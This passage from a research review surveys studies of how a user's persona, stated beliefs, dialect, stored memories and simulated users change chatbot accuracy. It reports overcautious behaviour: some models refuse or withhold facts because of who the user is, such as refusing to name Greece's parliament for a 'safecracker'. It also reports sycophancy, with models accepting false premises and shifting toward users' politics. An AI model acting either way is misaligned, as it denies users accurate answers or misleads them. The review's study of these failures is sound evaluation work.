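Akpinar and colleagues mainly varied how well the person suited the question, and did not compare demographic groups. The examples below use the question "At which university did Jürgen Aschoff study medicine?" Aschoff was a pioneer of research on biological rhythms.

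| Type of persona | Example |
|---|---|
| Matched to the question | A trainee researching the pioneers of the field |
| Unrelated to the question | An aspiring shipbroker |
| High, medium or low authority | A medical historian, a graduate student or a high school student |
| Advanced, developing or basic reading level | A researcher, a history enthusiast or a young child |
| Sceptical or credulous | Someone who demands primary sources, or someone who believes any biography on Wikipedia |
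| Adversarial | A conspiracy theorist who thinks institutions have manipulated academic records |

The researchers took up to 1,000 questions from each of five collections and removed any that seemed to ask for an opinion. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain general knowledge questions, PubMedQA covers biomedical research, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and TabFact asks whether a statement matches a Wikipedia table.

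This table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy changed when an unrelated persona came before the question. It covers four of the six models tested.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | −22.1 | −9.0 | −4.3 | −3.3 |
| SimpleQA | −7.1 | −0.1 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| TriviaQA | −27.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
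| GPQA | −3.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| TabFact | +1.2 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |

The large losses on general knowledge had almost disappeared in the newer models, but all four models did significantly worse on biomedical questions. Personas that matched the question tended to help there. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 45.1% to 47.8% with a matched persona and fell to 41.8% with an unrelated one.

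Akpinar and colleagues tested the more detailed personas only on three Claude models from 2024. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the user's authority or reading level changed accuracy by at most about 6 points. The user's attitude to evidence mattered much more on SimpleQA, where accuracy fell from 31.5% to 16.0% for sceptical users and to 14.5% for credulous ones. Telling credulous users whatever they would accept cannot fully explain these results, since accuracy fell almost as much for sceptical users. Any mention of evidence may have made the model more likely to hedge or decline, which would not count as answering correctly.

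To see why accuracy fell, a researcher and a language model together sorted 2,000 cases in which the persona had changed whether the answer was correct. A case could belong to several categories, including these:

- The model said it did not know (868 cases).
- It remarked that the question did not suit the person (565).
- It held back information because of what it thought the person intended (229).
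- It refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person (206).
- It refused on ethical grounds because of who the person was (65).
- It took on the person's identity (35).

In one case, a model that could name the Greek parliament, the Vouli, refused to do so for a "skilled safecracker" and warned against illegal activity. In another, a model that could name the hovercraft's inventor told a Colombian swimmer that the question did not seem related to swimming.

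The 2,000 cases do not show how often personas cause failures, since the sample included only answers that had changed. They may also reflect old models more than new ones. Judging from the published accuracy figures, Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for about half of the net loss across the six models.

These failures include many refusals, and the accuracy scores do not separate refusals from false answers.

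Akpinar and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the models to act as an objective question-answering assistant and give accurate, clear and concise answers. On SimpleQA, this instruction cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's relative change in accuracy from 22% to 0.3%, but Claude 3 Sonnet's only from 89% to 58%. The results in the preceding paragraphs all include the instruction, so models without it might do worse.

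Direct repeats of these tests on the leading assistants of late 2026 are hard to find, and the closest recent studies measured somewhat different things. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The user's stated identity changed the pronouns the models used and the length of their answers, but it did not weaken their safety warnings. These results do not show whether accuracy changed.

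*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) used ten personas to test models' knowledge of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points for the most advanced models, but personas raised the accuracy of the small Llama 3.1 8B by 10.4 points. The paper calls its method persona prompting, which often means giving the model a role, so its results may not apply to descriptions of the user. The results still fit the earlier studies, in which the effect of a persona depended heavily on the model.

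### True answers with different facts

An assistant can give two people different information without saying anything false. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *ConsistencyAI*. The first version of their test covered 19 models. For the revised version, in November 2025, they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as abortion access and the US trade deficit. They repeated each request for 100 personas from a collection designed to reflect the US population. The personas included details such as age, sex, education and occupation.

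The researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the vectors in pairs using cosine similarity:

similarity of u and v = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The top line, u · v, multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With 100 personas, each topic has 4,950 pairs of answers, and the score is their average similarity.

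Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector had only two numbers, one for how much an answer discusses rents and one for how much it discusses house prices. A tenant and a homeowner both ask how housing costs are changing. The tenant gets mostly facts about rents, (4, 1), and the homeowner gets mostly facts about prices, (1, 4). Both vectors have a length of √17, so the similarity is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4) ÷ 17, or 0.47. It would be 0.47 even if every fact in both answers were true, and it would be 1 if the assistant had given both people the same false figure in the same words.

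The models averaged 0.856, ranging from 0.672 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.914 for Grok 4. By topic, the US trade deficit scored highest (0.925) and housing costs lowest (0.821). Banyas and colleagues suggest that the trade deficit scores well because official agencies publish standard monthly figures, while housing costs vary by region and measure. If so, a topic's score depends on how many true facts there are to choose from as well as how much the model adapts to the user.

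Legitimate adaptation also lowers the score. When asked whether the US–Mexico border was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers, one of which compared border documents to a library card. Qwen3-Max opened with enforcement for a group of users whose average age was 39, and with geography for a group whose average age was 21. Banyas and colleagues suspect that the model was linking age and sex to political views, but it may only have been simplifying its answers for younger people.

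#### When the same persona asks again

Chatbots usually give somewhat different answers each time, even to the same person. Low similarity between answers to different personas therefore means little unless answers to a single persona are more alike. In the revised version of their paper, Banyas and colleagues checked this by asking each model the same question 100 times with one persona.

For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different personas were less similar than repeated answers to the same one. If personas had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. A second measure was the number of names of organisations, places and other entities that two answers shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. By this measure, only 14 of the 25 models were less consistent across personas than within one, about as many as expected by chance.

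Banyas and colleagues conclude that personas mainly change emphasis, while many models keep mentioning the same organisations and places. This is plausible, but the check used only one persona and one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food. That topic scored above average in the main test, so a comparison with a model's average over all 15 topics would make repeated answers look more consistent than they are.

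The check also covers too little to correct the ranking of models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score could mean either that it adapts to its users more than other models do or that its answers vary more regardless of who is asking. Missing answers may also distort some scores. Mistral Medium 3.1 had the lowest score on any topic (0.488, on the causes of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict), but several of its responses on that topic were blank or invalid.

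### Clues in names, dialect and writing

People rarely give a biography before asking a question. More often, a model could infer something about them from a name, a dialect or earlier messages.

Weeber and colleagues tested whether the type of clue matters. They gave seven models information about a user's age, gender or race in six ways and collected about 10.5 million responses to 1,666 questions. For each type of clue, they made 24 comparisons, one for each combination of eight tasks and the three characteristics.

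| How the model learned about the user | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The user stated it in the message | 20 of 24 |
| Earlier conversations written by real people | 9 of 24 |
| A name in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) | 1 of 24 |

Direct statements had the most effect, possibly because a user who mentions being 60 may want the model to take that into account. Weeber and colleagues warn that tests using only direct statements may overestimate how much answers vary in normal use. Their warning applies to both biography studies above. Real conversations still made a difference in nine comparisons, but another type of clue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only two of them.

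Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and added a new question to the end of each. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. A doctor confirmed that the right medical advice did not depend on the person's identity.

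Llama 3 responded differently to Black and White users on just under half of the medical questions, and was more likely overall to advise Black users to seek care. These differences were small shifts in the probability of a "yes". The average differences that Kearney and colleagues plot for gender and ethnicity are mostly about 0.1 or less on a log-odds scale. A shift of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%.

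The study also used the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer. People in different groups may have discussed different subjects, so the models could have been responding to what people talked about rather than how they wrote. Despite its title, the study measured consistency and did not check which answers were correct.

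Studies of dialect can measure accuracy directly by asking the same question in different dialects of English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models were less accurate on average when questions were not in standard American English. On the general knowledge test MMLU, accuracy on questions that a model got right in the standard version fell by 7 to 20 points when they were asked in Singaporean English or African American English.

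Those figures overstate the gap, because a model's score can only fall on questions it has already answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were also lucky guesses, which a model may not repeat even when the wording stays the same. Scores fell most for Singaporean English, which was also the dialect whose wording was least predictable to a language model. The models may therefore have had trouble understanding the questions, rather than treating the speakers as less capable.

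The gap was smaller with prompts from real people. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected more than 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. On tasks with a correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers, and no model's gap was much bigger. When the researchers also told the models whether the writer was a native speaker, all five did significantly better for native speakers. This matches Weeber and colleagues' finding about direct statements, but all these models date from 2024 or earlier.

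More recently, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested how the quality of a user's writing affects the answers. For *Lost in Translation*, they made 190,911 variants of real requests for help with writing and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but they did mirror weaker vocabulary and organisation, and the least fluent requests got worse answers. This result does not show that factual answers would suffer in the same way, since a user who asks for an essay might want it to match their own style.

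### Stored memories

An assistant with a memory feature can carry personal details from one conversation to the next, which can make its answers more accurate. For example, if a user mentioned their kidney disease in an earlier conversation, the assistant can warn them about ibuprofen without being told again. But it may also bring up details that have nothing to do with the question.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied cases where a model answers a factual question correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it. Their test covers 500 users and has 1,000 questions, half factual and half about the user.

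The share of answers that a user's history makes wrong can overstate the loss of accuracy, because the history may also correct other answers. If it makes eight right answers in 100 wrong and corrects five others, accuracy falls by only 3 points.

The researchers also had small language models act as students and larger ones as teachers. They chose questions that the students could not answer alone and let the students discuss each one with a teacher. Students whose teacher had a user's history were 10.5% less accurate on average than those whose teacher did not. The teachers were open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the effect in a leading commercial assistant could be quite different.

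Some evidence suggests that commercial products have this problem too. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant memories often interfered with a model's understanding of a request. Their method for selecting which memories to use fixed 80% of the bad cases they had seen in a large commercial assistant.

Memory is hard to test from outside, because companies do not fully explain what their assistants store or when they use it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give ChatGPT memories that suggested a user's politics. ChatGPT stored nothing when they repeated statements up to ten times, but it saved a view on abortion after a longer discussion. In answers on other subjects, it then used words such as "economy" and "local" more for the user with Republican views, and "democracy"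 and "global" more for the one with Democratic views. The test had only eight questions, mostly about views rather than facts, and used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

### Whether identity matters more in some subjects

Several of these studies compare subjects, but each has a weakness that makes the comparison difficult.

| Study | Subjects compared | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Science and common misconceptions | Claude 3 Opus lost more accuracy on science for the less educated Iranian user | Only two sets of questions, and old models |
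| Akpinar and colleagues | Five sets of questions | Biomedical questions suffered in all six models | The sets also differ in format and difficulty |
| Kearney and colleagues | Five kinds of advice and information | Llama 3 was more sensitive than Qwen3 on medicine, and Qwen3 more sensitive on politics and benefits | No measure of accuracy |
| Weeber and colleagues | Eight tasks | More differences in medical advice than in political questions | Most tasks have no agreed correct answer |
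| Banyas and colleagues | 15 topics | Similarity was lowest on housing costs | Repeated answers to the same persona on only one topic |

Weeber and colleagues offer the most useful comparison, because two of their tasks were about medicine. In one, the model advised whether the user should see a doctor, and in the other it judged whether a medical claim was true. Across the six types of clue and three characteristics, they found significant differences in 10 of 18 comparisons for the advice and 6 of 18 for the claims. The type of question therefore seems to matter as well as the subject. A request for advice is about the user, so a model has more reason to consider personal details, relevant or not.

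The restaurant study also varied users' age, sex and income, but it covered only one subject. None of the five studies in the table checked cited pages, so it is unclear whether a user's identity affects the quality of an assistant's sources. An assistant could search differently for different users and cite worse pages for some of them, even when its answer stays the same.

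## Users described by what they believe

An assistant can infer little about a user's beliefs from the fact that the user is an orthodontist, but many users reveal their beliefs directly. They may state a belief or ask a question that makes sense only if the belief is true. A neutral question does neither, and tests that mix these three kinds of prompt can give misleading results.

### One false claim in three questions

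The false claim that baking makes honey safe for babies is an invented example of how the wording could affect each step. The claim is false because the inside of a cake stays below about 100°C, and the spores that cause infant botulism can survive that temperature.

| | Question | Search | Pages found | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | "Does baking make honey safe for a baby?" | Baked honey and infant botulism | Health agencies' advice on honey | "No, the spores can survive baking." |
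| Stated belief | "I'm fairly sure baking makes honey safe for babies. Am I right?" | The same, perhaps with "safe" added | Mostly the same pages, plus some recipe sites | The same correction, perhaps softened |
| False premise | "How long should I bake honey to make it safe for my baby?" | Time and temperature that kill botulism spores | Food-safety advice on canning | A time and a temperature |

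The assistant has to check whether a claim is true both when a user asks about it neutrally and when a user states it as a belief, so similar searches would work in both cases. When the user states a belief, the main risk is that the assistant softens its correction to avoid contradicting them.

The question with the false premise is only about how long to bake the honey, so an assistant can answer it without checking whether baking kills the spores. Food-safety pages give about three minutes at 121°C as the time needed to kill them, but that figure applies to canning under pressure. An assistant that based baking advice on it would be citing a correct figure from a reputable page, and the advice could still make a baby seriously ill.

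### Stated beliefs and requests to write

In an early test of this kind, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) worded each of 1,945 health claims in five ways. For the claim that COVID does not affect vegetarians, the user asked a neutral question, leaned towards believing it, mentioned having read a study about it, asked for a report validating it, or demanded an article presenting it as fact.

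The models date from October 2023, so the rates are historical. This table shows how often two of them agreed with false claims.

| | Neutral question | Mentions a study | Asks for a report | Demands an article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26% | 32% | 52% | 62% |
| Bing Copilot, with web search | 23% | 22% | 29% | 28% |

The largest increase for ChatGPT came when the user switched from asking for information to asking for a document. Someone who asks for an article may not believe the claim, and much of the overall increase therefore comes from following instructions rather than agreeing with a belief.

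When the user mentioned a study, ChatGPT agreed with more of the false claims but also with more of the true ones (81%, up from 72%), so its accuracy across all the claims fell by only 1.5 points. An overall accuracy score would have hidden most of the effect of belief. A test of agreement therefore needs to include both true and false claims and score them separately.

Bing Copilot was much steadier, and Kaur and colleagues suggest that it may have retrieved the same web pages however the user worded the request. Some of those pages were poor. In a sample of 100 neutral questions where Bing agreed with a false claim, it agreed without reservation in 24, largely because the article it had found supported the claim.

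### Premises that sound plausible

In linguistics, a presupposition is an assumption built into a sentence. "Did the audience applaud after her speech?" presupposes that she gave a speech, and so does "Did the audience not applaud after her speech?" Answering yes or no accepts the assumption.

For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 German questions that each assumed a politician was at a rival party's conference. They varied the grammar, the parties and how likely the event sounded. People then judged whether each model had rejected the assumption, accepted it or replied unclearly.

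OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10% of the assumptions, Meta's Llama 3 8B accepted 50% and Mistral 7B accepted 92%. All three are 2024 models, and the last two are small, so these rates are a poor guide to current assistants. The differences among GPT-4o's own answers are more useful. It accepted 18% of assumptions about ordinary events, such as giving a speech, but 2% of those about unlikely ones, such as singing karaoke. It also accepted 20% when the two parties were the Left and the centre-left SPD, but about 4% when one of them was the far-right AfD. Negating the question made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

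People's mistakes usually sound plausible, because people, like chatbots, notice implausible ones more easily. A test with absurd premises will therefore tend to underestimate how often chatbots accept false ones from users.

### False premises about the news

Suzgun and colleagues tested newer products with questions containing plausible mistakes. On four days of their BBC news test, they used Gemini 3 Flash to change one fact in each English question. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Another question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, and one option accurately described the nine victims.

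Four chatbots answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly but scored between 19% and 70% on 100 altered questions. The altered questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

| | Correct | Pointed out the false premise | Pointed it out but got the question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% | At least 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% | At least 32% |
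| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% | At least 17% |

GPT-5 did not point out the false premise in 64 of its 100 answers, which Suzgun and colleagues describe as accepting invented facts. Some of those 64 may still have been among the 19 answers that were correct, so GPT-5 gave a wrong answer without pointing out the false premise in between 45 and 64 cases.

Detecting a false premise and finding the right answer are different skills. An assistant can detect that the Heritage Foundation did not produce the figure without identifying who did. It can also answer from the right facts without telling the user that the premise was false. Grok did something like this in at least 11 cases, where its answer was correct but included no warning.

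The scoring makes recovery hard to measure, however. Suzgun and colleagues say that a chatbot could succeed by rejecting the premise or by recovering the facts, but they treat abstaining as the correct answer. Suppose a chatbot wrote that the figure was 53% but came from the Center for Progressive Reform, and then chose 53%. It would lose the mark, although a real user would have learned what they needed. Some of Claude's 32 or more failures of this kind may have been useful replies.

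The same rule rewards excessive caution, since a chatbot that always chose "Insufficient information" would score 100%. Offering that option on the unaltered questions too would show how often each chatbot abstains when it should answer. Suzgun and colleagues call the results suggestive, because they cover four days, one language and one way of altering questions. GPT-5's low rate of pointing out mistakes is still a serious weakness, because that rate does not depend on which option counted as correct.

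### Political identity and political opinion

A user's stated opinion and identity can also pull a model in different directions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

The researchers gave 13 models 450 short news items about US policy disputes and asked for an opinion on each. Some prompts also contained a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion about the issue, or both. The nine groups came from a Pew Research Center study and ranged from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three judge models placed each answer on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

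Fu and colleagues measured how easily each signal moved a model by subtracting the model's average shift for left-leaning users from its average shift for right-leaning users. A negative result means the model moved away from the user's side.

| | Effect of identity | Effect of stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 4.6 | 10.3 |

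Models that reacted more strongly to a user's identity tended to react less strongly to the user's stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). A test that used only stated opinions would have missed how strongly Kimi responds to a user's political group.

When both identity and opinion were present, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, which was less than the 6.6 to 10.5 points from adding the two separate shifts. When the two conflicted, models sometimes shifted toward the user's identity. Kimi, for example, moved 6.9 points to the right for a "Committed Conservative" who had expressed a left-leaning opinion.

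"Identity" here means a political label such as "Committed Conservative", which reveals much more about a person's beliefs than their age or job would. The models were also asked for opinions, which have no correct answer, so a shift in their answers is not a factual error.

The study's closest measure of factual quality is the share of answers that left out one side's facts or arguments. This share was 9% when the chatbot had no information about the user, 20% when it was given the user's identity, 28% when given the user's opinion and 39% when given both. Such answers could still consist entirely of true, well-sourced statements.

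Giving a model political views did little to stop users from shifting its position. In a further test of five models, an assigned persona changed a model's starting position but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users shifted that position.

### What NewsGuard's averages mean

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests chatbots on each false claim using three types of user. The innocent user asks about the claim neutrally, the leading user assumes it is true and asks for details, and the malign user tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Analysts record whether the chatbot debunks the claim, gives no real answer or repeats the falsehood.

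The headline figure is usually an average over all three roles. For example, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The rates for individual roles can be very different from the average, as Blachez (2026) shows for ten false claims about the Iran war in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*.

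| Le Chat repeated the claim | Innocent | Leading | Malign | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| French | 10% | 70% | 90% | 57% |

The average would match what users experience only if a third of them were malign. If 80% of questions were innocent, 15% leading and 5% malign, the English rate would be (0.80 × 10) + (0.15 × 60) + (0.05 × 80), or 21%. Those shares are invented, and the true ones are unknown. Each role's figure also comes from only ten answers, so one answer changes it by ten percentage points.

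NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts on the grounds that people use chatbots in these ways. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but not to give them equal weight. The malign user already knows the claim is false, so a failure in that role shows how easily someone could misuse the chatbot, not how often it misleads the person asking.

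Malign prompts caused most of the failures in a test of voice assistants. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested three assistants on 20 false claims, using an innocent, a leading and a malign prompt for each claim. ChatGPT Voice repeated falsehoods in 13 of 60 answers and Gemini Live in 14, while Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none. Malign prompts accounted for nine failures by one of the first two and ten by the other, but the article is inconsistent about which had which. On the 40 innocent and leading prompts, each of the two failed only three to five times.

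Results also varied by subject. ChatGPT Voice repeated no false health claims and Gemini Live did so in one of 15 answers, but they failed on 33% and 40% of prompts about foreign disinformation, respectively.

### Why the effect of belief varies

In the five-topic comparison by Vykopal and colleagues, prompts from people who believed a claim changed credible groundedness by less than three points. In the news test, however, false premises lowered the accuracy of leading chatbots by at least 26 points. Differences in claims, wording and scoring can explain much of this contrast.

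Fact-checkers had already covered the claims in the five-topic comparison, but nobody had corrected the mistakes in the altered news questions, because the researchers had just invented them. Kaur and colleagues saw a similar contrast within one study when they added 166 invented health claims. When the prompt changed from a neutral question to a demand for an article, Bing's agreement with well-known false claims rose only from 23% to 28%, while its agreement with the invented claims rose from about half to 71%.

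Chatbots can make errors about new claims even when the user shows no sign of believing them. Full Fact (2026) put neutral questions to chatbots just before publishing each fact check and recorded 33 major errors in the answers over five months. It does not give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. When its staff asked again after publication, several chatbots gave corrected answers, often citing the new article. All three models that had accepted a fake photo of a broken Ryanair window now rejected it. Other chatbots repeated their errors, and Grok corrected one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

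Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then the fact checks could have been helping the website answer, so Google's result does not show how it would have answered earlier.

The form of the question matters too. The believers in the five-topic study named the claim openly, which invites the assistant to check it, whereas a false premise directs attention to something else. Le Chat's rise from 10% with innocent prompts to 60% with leading ones fits this explanation, since the underlying claims were the same. NPR also used both forms of question but published only combined results, so they don't show how much the premise mattered.

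The five-topic comparison measured credible groundedness, while the news test scored the final choice. A user's belief can affect both, as when Le Chat answered a leading question about a typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier by citing a pro-Kremlin site. It can also change the answer even when the sources are credible. For example, an assistant could wrongly attribute the 53% figure to the Heritage Foundation and cite the BBC article that contains the number. A judge model that missed the organisation's name would count the claim as supported.

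## Simulated users compared with real people

Most of the evidence on how users' identities and beliefs affect answers comes from prompts that researchers wrote, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. A simulated user is a script or language model that stands in for a person during a test. It costs little and can repeat a test exactly, but its results apply to real users only if it behaves as they do in the ways that affect the answer.

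### Kinds of simulated user

Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant gives parents safe advice about honey. They could simulate the parent in several ways.

| Simulated parent | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed template, such as "I'm sure baking makes honey safe. Am I right?" | Whether one cue changes the answer | How often parents word the question this way |
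| A biography before the question | Whether stated details about the parent change the answer | How parents reveal such details in practice |
| A scripted follow-up, such as "Are you sure?" | Whether the assistant keeps to its answer under fixed pressure | Whether a parent would press the point |
| A language model told to play a parent | How the assistant handles a changing conversation | Whether real parents would say the same things |
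| A language model with a profile drawn from real conversations | The same, with more lifelike messages | How people unlike those in the conversations behave |

Templates are useful because they isolate one cue. If two prompts differ only in the parent's stated belief, a consistent difference in the answers must come from that belief. However, the researchers decide what the parent asks. A real parent might ask about cake without mentioning honey, leave out the baby's age or stop reading the answer after the first sentence.

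A language model playing the parent can leave out details and ask follow-up questions, but developers train most models to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play a hurried parent. None of these methods can show what a parent believes after reading the answer, and any belief a model reports is only generated text.

### Shopping tasks in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results with simulated users predict how often real people succeed. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests, such as returning an order to an online shop. The user receives written instructions and talks to the agent. The task succeeds if the agent makes the right changes to the shop's database and gives the user all the required information. The agent was always GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

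The choice of simulator alone changed the agent's success rate. Over 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. They chose 18 tasks by their success rates with simulated users, taking three tasks at each of six levels from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The average for US participants was 4.8 points lower, at 45.2%, but the gap between simulated and real users at each level averaged 15.1 points.

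The errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where simulated users never succeeded, US participants succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time, US participants succeeded 39.0%. In all the countries, simulated users succeeded more often than real participants on the easiest tasks.

Chance probably explains some of the error at the extremes, because Seshadri and colleagues set the difficulty levels from only five simulated runs per task. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of showing no successes in five runs. Some "0%" tasks were therefore probably easier than they looked, and some "100%" tasks harder. Chance cannot easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

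The table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |

Simulated users were worse substitutes for Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than for other participants. Among US participants of all ages, AAVE speakers succeeded 39.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The AAVE speakers were Black and the Standard American English speakers were White, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences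 between the groups.

Simulated customers were also more polite, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, about twice as often as people did. The researchers blamed the user alone for 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people and 40.0% of 45 with simulated customers. Tests with simulated customers may therefore miss many of the misunderstandings that cause real conversations to fail.

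A larger study of the same benchmark found similar problems. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulators tended to give all their information at once and to quietly change course after an agent's mistake rather than object. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

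### Better agreement with user profiles

Simulated users did much better in *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on a maths problem or a document. GPT-4o then played each user and, in a separate step, scored the assistants. The researchers averaged these scores and the people's own ratings within 27 groups of conversations per task, such as one assistant on maths problems of one difficulty, and compared the averages.

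With a basic simulator, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the user raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles described habits such as how long a person's messages were and how often they asked for clarification. In maths, people wrote 15.5 words per message on average. The simulator wrote 89.5 without a profile and 23.5 with one.

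These results don't contradict the shopping study, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If people succeed with three assistants 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, and a simulator predicts 70%, 80% and 90%, the rank correlation is perfect although every prediction is 40 points too high. A simulator can therefore be useful for choosing between assistants even if it poorly predicts how often people will succeed.

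Dou and colleagues also built each profile from the same conversation the simulator later re-enacted. A note in a profile that a user kept asking for clarification may partly reflect how badly the assistant explained things. Agreement could be lower for new users, because there are no earlier records of the conversations being simulated.

### Trust and disagreement

Whether people check an answer matters as much for grounding as what they ask. The Rel-A.I. study showed 50 people a question and the opening words of an AI's answer, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) repeated the study with language models in place of people. The table shows the range across five subjects for people and for Mistral Small, the model whose results were closest to theirs.

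| Opening words | People who would rely on it | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, such as "I'm certain it's" | 83–90% | 33–53% |
| Moderate, such as "I think it's" | 50–60% | 24–45% |
| Uncertain, such as "I'm not sure it's" | 6–15% | 7–15% |

Mistral Small's rates changed with the wording in the right direction but far too little, and they were wrong by 22.5 points on average. Its predictions of how reliance differed between subjects such as law and mathematics were wrong by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for assuming no difference between subjects.

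Personas, which are varied descriptions of the user, did not solve the problem. For Phi 3.5 mini, a small Microsoft model, they cut the error in the overall rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2 points. Wang and Hu tested only open-weight models from 2024, so current leading models might do better. The human figures are also uncertain because they come from a single small study.

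Simulated users can also react differently from real people when an assistant disagrees with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's, and had GPT-6 Luna write its own version of the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

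Luna responded much more than real users did to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's claim that a judge model considered false, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, while real users did so 12% of the time. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

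A simulated believer may correct the false belief it is supposed to hold, which is a serious weakness in tests of false beliefs. The problem varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 adjusted to disagreement much as real users did, although they pushed back too often overall. Huang used language models to label the messages, so the exact rates are less certain than the contrast between Luna and real users.

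### How far this applies to factual questions

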